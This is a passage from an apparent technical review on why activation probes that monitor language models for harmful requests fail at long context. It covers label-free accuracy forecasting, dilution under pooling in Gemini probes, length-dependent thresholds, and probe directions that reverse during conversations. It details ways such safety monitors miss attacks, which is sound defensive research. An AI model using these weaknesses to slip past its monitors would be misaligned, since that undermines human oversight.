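The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the disagreement, so it does not imply that every probe's accuracy is unknowable under every shift. The two versions might give a particular probe the same accuracy. Case D shows that they give different accuracies for the probe in the example.

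An assumption about the shift can remove the ambiguity, but different assumptions give different forecasts. Suppose 80% of long inputs now lie in the cluster around (0, 0) and 20% in the one around (2, 0). Under label shift, only the class proportions change and inputs within each class are distributed as before, so harmful inputs have become rarer and the probe's overall error rate is 13.4%. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y|x) does not, which gives an error rate of 25.7%, and the unlabelled data provide no reason to prefer either figure.

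Garg and colleagues use an example of this form to show that no single method can work for both kinds of shift. They also claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but they miss some exceptions because of a sign error in their derivation. For example, if the threshold is 1, halfway between the clusters, the error rate is 15.9% under both assumptions. Their conclusion still holds because it requires only one classifier with two different error rates.

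Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a related limit for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one at a chosen rate. Even perfect knowledge of the distribution of unlabelled inputs does not determine which labels go with which inputs. The paper notes that guarantees are still possible under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links the old data to the new.

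Most methods for estimating performance without labels assume covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Importance weighting, a standard method, gives more weight to labelled reference examples that resemble the new inputs, then calculates performance on the weighted set. Of the four cases above, only A, the harmless one, satisfies the covariate shift assumption. In D, importance weighting would give every example a weight of 1 and estimate an AUROC of 0.921.

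Importance weighting is also difficult at long context because it needs reference examples in every region where the new inputs fall. If a classifier can separate short from long hidden states almost perfectly, very few short prompts resemble the long ones, so the estimate depends on a handful of examples with very large weights.

For long context, it might be more natural to assume that length moves every hidden state by the same amount and leaves the share of harmful inputs unchanged. An analyst who assumed this could forecast B exactly. The average of all probe scores rises from 1 to 2, so benign scores must now average 1, which implies a false-positive rate of 9.2%. In C the assumption is false and would lead the analyst to forecast no change. But the variance of the probe scores falls from 2 to 1, which cannot happen if every hidden state moves by the same amount, so the analyst would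 have a warning. D is the only case where the probe fails but passes every check that can be made without labels. A few labels would reveal the failure. With five pairs of one harmful and one benign input, the probability that the harmful input scores higher in most pairs is above 99% if nothing has changed and below 1% in D.

### Earlier attempts to forecast accuracy

Despite this limit, researchers have often predicted accuracy quite well without labels, because many real shifts are milder than case D. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) is the closest precedent for a shift score. They took a classifier that sorts photographs into 12 kinds of object and created 1,600 altered versions of a labelled image set by replacing backgrounds and changing properties such as rotation and brightness. The labels carried over, so they knew the classifier's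 accuracy on every version. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the Fréchet distance between each version and the training images was about −0.91.

They then fitted a straight line to predict accuracy from the distance and applied it to real datasets. It predicted 83.87% for PASCAL, close to the true 86.13%, but 79.77% for Caltech, where the true accuracy was 93.40%. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered training images, so the distance was large but did not reduce accuracy, much as in case A. A neural network that received the mean and a compressed covariance along with the distance predicted 89.39% for Caltech, so information about where the data had moved, and not only how far, improved the forecast.

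The equivalent for long context would be to pad labelled short prompts with filler of various lengths, measure the shift and the probe's performance at each length, and fit a rule that links them. Each padded prompt keeps its original label as long as the filler doesn't change which label is correct. This would avoid the need for labelled long documents, but the rule may not hold for natural long documents if padded prompts behave differently from them.

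Garg and colleagues give reason for caution on that point. They used altered images of familiar subgroups to fit a regression that predicts a classifier's accuracy from the drop in its average confidence. They then applied the regression to subgroups absent from training, such as new varieties within a known class of animal. On one such dataset, fitting the regression reduced the average prediction error from 24.41 to 13.26 percentage points. Their own method, which needs no labelled shifted data, had a lower error of 10.22 points.

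That method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled reference examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. The forecast error rate is the share of new inputs below the same cut-off. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 8% of reference examples, the cut-off is set so that 8% of them fall below it. If 20% of new inputs fall below it, the forecast error rate is 20%. The method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones in their tests. A linear probe's confidence grows with the distance between an input's score and the probe's threshold. In case D the distribution of those distances is unchanged, so the forecast would be unchanged too.

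Another approach uses the agreement between several classifiers. Earlier work found that, across many models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data often fall on a straight line when both are rescaled with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting that line requires labels for the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels, often follows a line with almost the same slope and intercept.

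An analyst can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of a standard image test, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 80% accuracy on the original test, it predicts 70.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the line fitted with labels predicts 68.7%. Agreement can also give some indication of when this method will fail. On a dataset of tissue images for cancer detection, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

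In 2022 the matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, which would have ruled out linear probes. But *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reported the effect in linear models that use the internal representations of CLIP, a network trained on images and text. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) then proved in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* that it can arise for linear classifiers when each class is normally distributed.

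Both results depend on classifiers that start from random weights and stay somewhat different after training. This could be a problem for probes, because regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so probes trained to completion on the same data would all be the same. An operator would have to stop training early or make the probes differ in some other way. Agreement is also calculated from unlabelled inputs, so any set of probes would agree exactly as often in case D as before the swap.

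### Comparing a frozen probe with a refit one

With labelled long inputs, an analyst can compare the frozen probe's direction w with the direction w* of a refit probe. The ordinary cosine between the two is a poor guide to performance, because it counts differences along directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) corrects this with the covariance Σ of the long inputs:

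MCS(w, w*) = wᵀΣw* / (√(wᵀΣw) √(w*ᵀΣw*)).

MCS is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same inputs, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 in cases A and B, 0 in C and −1 in D, which matches the order of the AUROC values. MCS does not reflect the rise in false positives in B, because it uses neither the mean of the long inputs nor the probe's threshold.

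*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* first reported that MCS predicts how well a probe for true and false statements ranks examples of an unfamiliar type. A linear fit on MCS predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues later explained why the relationship is nearly linear.

Their argument assumes equal numbers of positives and negatives and normally distributed probe scores within each class. Let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ_c the average covariance within a class. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

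s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣ_c w),

the gap between the average scores of the classes in units of their spread. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative is normal, with mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀΣ_c w. The probability that this difference is positive is the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2).

In the two-dimensional example s = 2, which gives the 0.921 above.

The next step is to write MCS in terms of s as well. The best possible direction for separating the classes, known as Fisher's discriminant, is w* = Σ_c⁻¹δ. Its SNR is z = √(δᵀΣ_c⁻¹δ), the Fisher distance. With balanced classes, the total covariance is Σ = Σ_c + ¼δδᵀ. Substituting both into the definition of MCS gives

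MCS = (s/z) √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)].

When z is large, MCS approaches s/√(4 + s²). AUROC and MCS are then both S-shaped functions of s that flatten out at similar rates, so a plot of AUROC against MCS is nearly straight, with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.564) at the centre.

| SNR of the frozen probe | AUROC | MCS when z is large | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
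| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.243 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.447 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.894 | 1.004 |

The line is within about 0.02 of the true curve in these rows, though it exceeds 1 at the top, where the curve has to bend.

Ying and colleagues tested the relationship on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. For each pair of datasets in the same domain, they trained a probe on one, used half of the other to fit the reference probe and calculate MCS, and measured the first probe's AUROC on the remaining half. They ran the truthfulness tests on three models and at four layers of the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. The R² between MCS and AUROC was at least 0.93 in all eight conditions. With the ordinary cosine instead of MCS, it was never above 0.73, and on the general language tasks it was 0.06. Replacing the full covariance in MCS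 with only the variance of each coordinate, which ignores correlations between coordinates, reduced R² on those tasks from 0.936 to 0.002.

The relationship weakens in four situations. One is using the within-class covariance Σ_c in place of Σ. MCS then equals s/z, which does not cancel the S-shape of AUROC, and R² on the main dataset fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Another is replacing the reference direction with the simple difference between class means, which lowered R² to 0.79. The second case matters to anyone comparing a probe with a mean-difference steering vector.

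Class imbalance is a third problem, and it is likely in deployment, where harmful requests are normally rare. The factor of ¼ in the formula becomes π(1 − π), where π is the share of positives, and the slope steepens as π moves away from one half. A single line fitted to simulated data with shares from 50% down to 0.4% had an R² of 0.84. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating MCS on a balanced sample.

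The last is a small Fisher distance, which gives each task its own slope. Pooling simulated tasks with z between 0.1 and 2 gave an R² of 0.666. The two-dimensional example is also such a case, with z = 2. Its AUROC of 0.921 corresponds to an MCS of 1, but the same AUROC would correspond to an MCS of 0.71 if z were large.

Every language-model task in the experiments had z above 20, but this probably overstates how well the classes separate. Ying and colleagues calculated z on the same examples they used to fit the reference probe, and for Llama-3.3-70B they had at most about 2,000 examples in 8,192 dimensions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on fresh inputs has an SNR of only 3.3. With enough labelled examples to estimate the covariance well, z could be far smaller, and the slope might then vary more from task to task.

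The main obstacle to using MCS at long context is that finding w* requires labelled target data. Anyone with enough labelled long inputs to fit a reference probe could measure the frozen probe's AUROC on them directly. MCS is therefore better suited to explaining a failure, by showing that the frozen and refit directions have diverged, than to predicting one. The algebra would hold for long inputs that met its assumptions, but none of the datasets varied input length, so the experiments don't show whether long inputs meet them.

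Ying and colleagues suggest that unsupervised methods might find the reference direction without labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite scores. In case C, such a method could find the second axis and correctly give an MCS of 0. In case D, it could find the first axis but could not determine which end was harmful, so the MCS could be 1 or −1.

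## Probe failures that come from pooling over many tokens

The examples above gave each input a single hidden state, but a real prompt has one for every token. The rule for pooling them can make a probe fail on long inputs even if each token's hidden state is the same as it would be in a short input. Pooling explains much of the failure Google DeepMind observed in its Gemini probes, although its experiments do not rule out a shift in the hidden states as well.

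### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token in the prompt scores 0. Under mean pooling, a prompt of n tokens scores 500/n, which is 0.5 for 1,000 tokens and about 0.0006 for 900,000. A probe with a threshold of 0.1 would catch the request in the shorter prompt and miss it in the longer one, even though the request's tokens score the same in both.

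Max pooling takes the highest token score, so the request scores 5 at any length. The problem is false alarms, because every additional benign token is another chance to cross the threshold. If each benign token does so independently with probability p, the false-positive rate for a prompt of n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a million, this is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

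Real tokens are not independent. A variable name that triggers the probe may appear on many lines of the same program. If false triggers came in groups of ten, a 900,000-token prompt would contain 0.09 groups on average instead of 0.9 separate triggers, and the false-positive rate would be 8.6%. The rate would still rise with length, but from a much lower level.

The same applies to monitors that check a model's output as it appears. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor's false-alarm risk as the probability that it raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. A monitor that stops at the first alarm therefore uses max pooling in effect.

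Attention pooling averages over tokens using weights that sum to one and are proportional to the exponential of a learned attention score. If that score is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for benign ones, each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight. This delays the dilution of the harmful tokens as benign tokens accumulate, but does not prevent it.

| Tokens in prompt | Harmful prompt's score, mean pooling | Harmful prompt's score, attention pooling | False-positive rate, max pooling |
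|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | 0.0006 | 0.08 | 59% |

A rolling window is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a probe that averages the scores in every window of consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, one token that scores 10 among zeros raises the average only to 1, while a 100-token request that scores 5 throughout fills whole windows and still averages 5. Longer prompts contain more windows, so false positives can still increase with length, but isolated high-scoring tokens have much less effect.

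Whether a shift score detects these failures depends on which activations the analyst compares. Comparing the same tokens in short and long prompts would show no shift, because their activations don't change in these examples. A shift score computed on averaged hidden states would change, since benign text makes up a growing share of the average. But that share is already 99% at 10,000 tokens, so the average can barely change after that, while the probe's score under mean pooling falls by another factor of 90. Under max pooling, the false-positive rate depends only on p and n. In these examples, token count predicts the failure, and a shift score doesn't improve the prediction.

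### The Gemini experiments

In a study published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on middle-layer hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples, none of which was a long prompt. They then built long test prompts from short ones. For the benign set, they took ordinary coding requests from user traffic, had Gemini recall GitHub repositories with related content, and kept those with permissive licences. They added this code before or after the request until the prompt neared the maximum length. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For attacks, they used a similar process, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

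The test set contained 812 benign long prompts. Almost all the reported miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the set contained 231 long attacks.

For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on benign security questions 2, so one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. The validation data consisted of short attacks and short ordinary traffic, so no long prompt influenced the threshold.

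The table gives missed attacks and false positives on ordinary traffic for eight of the probes. Each head of a probe is a separate set of learned weights with its own score, and the probe adds these scores up. All but the two linear probes pass each hidden state through a small neural network before pooling.

| Probe and pooling | Short: false positives | Short: missed attacks | Long: false positives | Long: missed attacks |
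|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 1.01% | 11.37% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Trained with attention, maximum in use | 1.88% | 8.35% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Maximum in training and use | 0.3% | 15.31% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 heads | 1.12% | 9.51% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
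| Rolling-window attention | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The errors mostly go in the direction expected from the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes miss nearly all the attacks, and the probes that take a maximum raise more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe overtriggers on long contexts, but in their results it flagged none of the benign long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

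The number of heads may explain why one max-type probe did so much worse than the other. If benign token scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 900,000 is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above the highest of 1,000. Summed over ten heads, the increase is 16 standard deviations, and over 20 heads it is 32, but going from ten heads to 20 increases the random variation in the total by only a factor of √2 if the heads are independent. Luck may also have contributed, because the researchers trained every probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data, and the test performance of max-type probes varied widely between starting points.

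The rolling-window probe, with ten-token windows, missed 7 of the 231 attacks and flagged 10 of the 812 benign prompts. An automated search also found a probe that missed 4.76% of attacks and flagged 1.72% of benign prompts, but the search scored its candidates partly on long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that short data are enough.

Training on long prompts worked about equally well but cost 22 times as much. Hidden states from prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to write their own system to load them in parts. An attention probe can therefore detect attacks at this length, but the result does not explain what went wrong before. Retraining could have corrected for a shift in the hidden states or simply taught the probe to give harmful tokens far more weight.

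### How much of the failure was pooling

The two linear probes provide the cleanest comparison. The second is trained with mean pooling but combines token scores differently when in use. It keeps a running average, in which each new token counts for half and all earlier tokens together count for the other half, and takes the highest value that average reaches. Missed attacks fell from 99.13% to 1.73% with this change, though the threshold and possibly the trained probe also differ, because the researchers chose both anew for each pooling rule.

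The probe still separated attacks from benign prompts at 900,000 tokens, although its false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Lowering the threshold never reduces the true-positive rate, so one operating point with false-positive rate f and true-positive rate t guarantees an AUROC of at least t(1 − f). Here that bound is 0.85, which means the probe's token scores still carried a good deal of information.

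An appendix reports results with less weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. With this weighting, the same type of probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 4.19% of benign long prompts, which guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.91. The false positive rate of the attention-trained probe with a maximum fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 2.16%, so many of the false alarms came from a threshold that was too low for long prompts. The mean-pooled linear probe missed every long attack. Kramár and colleagues don't report its AUROC, so we can't rule out that a much lower threshold would have caught some of these attacks.

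Replacing the mean raised the linear probe's weighted test error across all datasets from 6.18% to 8.63%, because false positives count heavily under the main weighting. The probe then flagged 75.41% of benign multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8.20% when it used the mean. The rolling-window probe had a test error of 2.64%.

The position of the harmful request also supports dilution as the explanation. If Gemini's tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, as in most language models, a request at the very start of a prompt has the same hidden states whether or not 900,000 tokens of code follow it. The mean-pooled probe missed 229 of 231 attacks, so unless very few attacks opened with the request, it missed nearly all of those that did. If the three positions were equally common, for example, it missed at least 75 of the 77 attacks that opened with the request.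 The code cannot have shifted the request's hidden states in those prompts, and dilution is enough to explain the misses.

That does not show what happened to requests at the end, whose hidden states could depend on all the code before them. The paper does not compare hidden states or probe scores token by token, or test intermediate lengths. The long prompts also differ from the short ones in content because they are almost entirely source code. The experiments show that pooling caused a large part of the failure, but not whether representational shift also made a small contribution.

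Existing data could show whether probes miss more requests at the end of a prompt than at the start. Under a fixed pooling rule, that pattern would suggest that the request's hidden states had changed. For false positives, an analyst could cut each benign prompt into pieces of 10,000 tokens, run the model on each piece separately and compare the highest score with the score of the whole prompt. Both scores would cover the same number of tokens, so any difference would come from the longer context.

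Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model prompted to classify the same inputs as text, also missed more long attacks than short ones (55.41% versus 11.37%), although it has no separate pooling step. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks, missing 6.06% of them and 8.58% of short ones. Long prompts may therefore be harder for weaker models for reasons other than pooling, but these classifiers work so differently from probes that the comparison provides little evidence about hidden states.

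*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo strongly rotates the hidden state of the affected token, but the effect fades quickly over later tokens. Probes that combined many positions lost at most 0.5 percentage points when the changes were local. When the changes were spread across the text, even attention and max pooling lost about 3.8 points. If long context also shifted activations across the whole text, and the shift were large along the probe's direction, changing the pooling rule would probably not have fixed the Gemini probe so completely.

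Pooling also matters at more ordinary lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of false statements in long answers from three models. On Mistral-Nemo, max pooling beat mean pooling by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. The lead also grew on a 70-billion-parameter model, from 2.8 to 4.6 points, but shrank on the third model, from 1.3 to 1.0. Both methods improved with length on Mistral-Nemo, but max pooling improved more, so dilution can reduce the benefit of longer text without making a detector worse.

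### Thresholds that depend on length

Even when a probe ranks inputs well, one threshold may not suit every input length. Detectors of AI-generated text have the same problem, because many average a statistic over tokens and flag a text if the average exceeds a threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived how the false-positive rate of such a threshold changes with text length.

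Suppose the per-token statistic has mean μ and standard deviation σ for human text. The average over n tokens then has standard deviation σ/√(ρn), where ρ is at most 1 and accounts for dependence between tokens. A threshold that gives a false-positive rate α at length n₀ is z standard deviations above the mean, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). At length n the same threshold is z√(n/n₀) standard deviations above it, so the false-positive rate becomes

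α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)).

The dependence between tokens cancels out. A threshold set for 1% false positives gives 5.0% at half the original length and 12.2% at a quarter.

Janga and Zhan checked the formula on simulated scores and on three real detectors, with the threshold set at 200 tokens. Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two related models, while the log-likelihood detector measures how predictable it is to one model. The predictions for Binoculars come from applying the formula at each length.

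| Tokens | Simulation, target 1%: predicted | Measured | Binoculars, target 5%: predicted | Measured | Log-likelihood, target 5%: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.1% | 29.5% | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 23.1% | 22.6% | 30% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 12.2% | 12.3% | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 1.07% | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The simulation satisfies the formula's assumptions almost exactly, so its close agreement with the formula mainly confirms the algebra. For Binoculars, the formula predicts the right direction but not the details. Binoculars scores are not normally distributed in the tails, and the 200-token set contained far fewer news articles than the other sets, which may have affected the threshold.

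The log-likelihood detector behaves differently because its average score for human text is not constant. It rises from −5.48 at 10 tokens to −3.46 at 200, probably because a model predicts words better once it has seen more of the text. This is the equivalent of a shift along a probe's direction, and the general formula adds a term for it inside Φ:

α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀) + √(ρn) [μ(n₀) − μ(n)]/σ).

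With this term, the predicted rate at 10 tokens is about 2.5%, much closer to the measured 1.0% than the simpler formula's 36%.

For a probe built on short prompts, the formula instead predicts fewer false positives as prompts get longer. A 1% false-positive rate would fall to about 0.0002% at four times the original length. The mean-pooled Gemini probe's rate fell only from 1.05% to 0.5% over a far larger change in length, probably because prompts differ in subject and averaging over more tokens does not remove those differences. Such differences can be large. In Janga and Zhan's results, a single log-likelihood threshold at 50 tokens flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news articles.

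Because of the extra term, averaging can also turn a tiny shift into a complete failure. Suppose a threshold set for 1% false positives at 1,000 tokens is applied at 900,000, token scores are independent, and prompts don't differ in subject. The false-positive rate is 0.04% if the mean token score rises by 0.07 standard deviations, but almost 100% if it rises by 0.08. Differences between prompts would make this transition more gradual. Either shift would barely change a whole-space shift score.

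As a remedy, Janga and Zhan test a separate threshold for each length, set on human text of that length. Averaged over 300 random splits of the data, the false-positive rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. A single threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens did much worse. The false-positive rate for Binoculars ranged from 10.6% down to 1.4%, so length bins need to be narrow. Shire and Kim likewise found that resetting a probe's threshold on benign prompts restored its false-positive rate after a model update.

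A detector can have the correct false-positive rate and still miss many positives. With a separate threshold for each length, Binoculars caught 10.5% of AI-generated passages at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. Detection improved with length because every token of a generated passage carries some evidence. In contrast, a harmful request inside a long prompt provides a fixed amount of evidence while the irrelevant text around it grows.

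Suppose each token's score in the earlier example varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold at each length is set for 1% false positives. With mean pooling, the probe would catch practically every harmful prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 3.6% of those with 900,000, where its AUROC would be 0.64. With max pooling, the threshold would have to rise from 4.26 to 5.59 between those lengths, but the request's 100 tokens score 5 on average, so at least one would almost certainly exceed even the higher threshold.

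## Directions that change meaning during a conversation

Pooling can make a probe fail even when every token's score stays the same, but the scores can also reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. After certain conversations, the probe scored the non-factual answers higher, but only on questions about the conversation's topic.

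### The factuality probe and its margin

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse its correct answer, so that "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity. Topic questions were about the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

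For every question, the researchers entered "Yes" and, separately, "No" as the model's reply and recorded the hidden state of that answer token. They could therefore score both answers, whichever one the model would have given. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and kept 10% for testing. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one, their measure of success is

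margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall. A shift that moves both answers to a question by the same amount cancels out, so the margin, like AUROC, measures ranking and not the operating point. Because the margin is a sum, one large reversal can outweigh several correctly ranked pairs.

The first test used a prompt of fewer than 100 words in which the user announces "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two questions with false answers follow. The margin on held-out generic questions shrank after the announcement and became negative over the next two exchanges. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both effects also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but with more noise.

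One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore refitted the probe on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always using the factual answer as the label. The resulting direction tracked factuality in both settings, and they used it for their main tests on longer conversations.

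### Conversations that reverse the probe

In the next experiments, the researchers replayed finished conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. The other was about chakras, and in it the model makes increasingly strange spiritual claims and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly constant while the margin for topic questions became negative. The pattern was similar at every layer where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model.

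Gemma's own answers changed as well. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

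An operator who tested the probe with generic questions during the chakras conversation would have found nothing wrong, even though the probe ranked answers about chakras backwards. The margin on generic questions can even fall when the margin on the topic improves. When the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the topic margin recovered substantially, though not to above chance, while the generic margin fell and accuracy on generic questions stayed at 94.8%.

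The generic margin is also stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. They picked the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, and they included the target conversations in that comparison. But the order of the question sets was the same at other layers, so this choice does not explain why topic questions behaved differently.

The topic margin reversed both in a consciousness conversation that Gemma had not written and when Gemma wrote its own replies. For the second test, the researchers changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies made that necessary. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Token count can only rise during a conversation, so it cannot track these swings.

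Stories had much less effect than conversations. The researchers asked for a ten-page story about a civilisation inside the sun, and the factuality margins barely changed after Gemma processed it. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, had a somewhat larger effect, but still far less than the conversations did. The researchers do not report token counts, so this isn't a controlled comparison of length. The results still suggest that content matters more than length, since a long story barely changed the probe's margins while a few exchanges of role-play reversed them.

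It is unclear how common such reversals are. The study covers only a few conversations, and its percentages for the consciousness questions are consistent with a set of 22 questions or a multiple of that. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. *Don't Ask* (2026) provides a counterexample with other concepts. Its probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity still separated the states that the researchers had instructed the models to adopt on turns 2 to 10, in all 32 combinations of model and concept. The separation was significant in 31 of these. It shrank for two concepts, from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity.

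### Steering in the changed context

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a steering vector keeps its effect. For the vector, they fitted a different direction to the hidden state just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, adding the vector made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the topic questions, as intended, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma more likely to answer "No".

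After the consciousness conversation, the steering vector still worked roughly as intended, even though the probe's margin had reversed there too. A reversed probe is therefore not a reliable sign that a steering vector for the same concept has reversed, although the comparison is loose because the two directions come from different token positions. An operator who had tested the vector only in the consciousness conversation would have had no warning about the other conversation.

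### Whether a shift score would have caught the reversal

Lampinen and colleagues do not report a label-free shift score, so their study does not show whether one would have predicted the failure. The same conversation precedes the generic and the topic questions, and it probably moves the hidden states of both. Their results therefore suggest that a whole-space score would help only if it were clearly higher for the topic questions than for the generic ones, and also higher after role-play than after a long story that does not cause the failure.

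Activation shift scores along the probe's direction would not change if factual and non-factual answers simply swapped probe scores, as in the label-swap example. In the consciousness conversation, all answers also moved somewhat towards the non-factual side, so the average probe score would have changed. But the average would change in the same way if both answers shifted equally and kept their ranking.

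An analyst can learn more by asking the same questions before and after the conversation, subtracting the score for "No" from the score for "Yes" on each question, and correlating these differences across the two occasions. Suppose four questions have differences of 4, 3, −3 and −4 before the conversation and −2, −1, 2 and 1 after it. The correlation is −0.94, so the analyst can detect the reversal without knowing the correct answers.

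This check needs no labels, but it assumes that the conversation has not changed the correct answers. It would raise a false alarm in the dialogues from *When Context Changes*, where a value changes partway through and a good probe should change with it. The questions also have to concern the topic of the conversation, because generic ones would give a falsely reassuring positive correlation. And the analyst has to run the extra questions through the model with the conversation as context, which takes more compute than measuring hidden states the model has already produced.

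Finding the probe's direction without labels does not avoid the problem either. Ying and colleagues suggested contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, as a source of reference directions. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly with no earlier conversation. After a conversation, these directions often scored at or below chance on topic questions, and often below chance even on generic ones. Lampinen and colleagues did not repeat the search after the conversation, so a direction found then might have done better.

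### Uncertainty probes on longer answers

Reversals within one conversation are an extreme case of the problem that *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found in probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. The researchers trained each probe on 1,800 examples and tested it on six datasets of questions and summaries. To score the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio, they discarded answers in order of estimated uncertainty and tracked the quality of the rest. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

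The table gives results for their most robust probe, a small neural network that reads the average middle-layer hidden state of the answer's tokens.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
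| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
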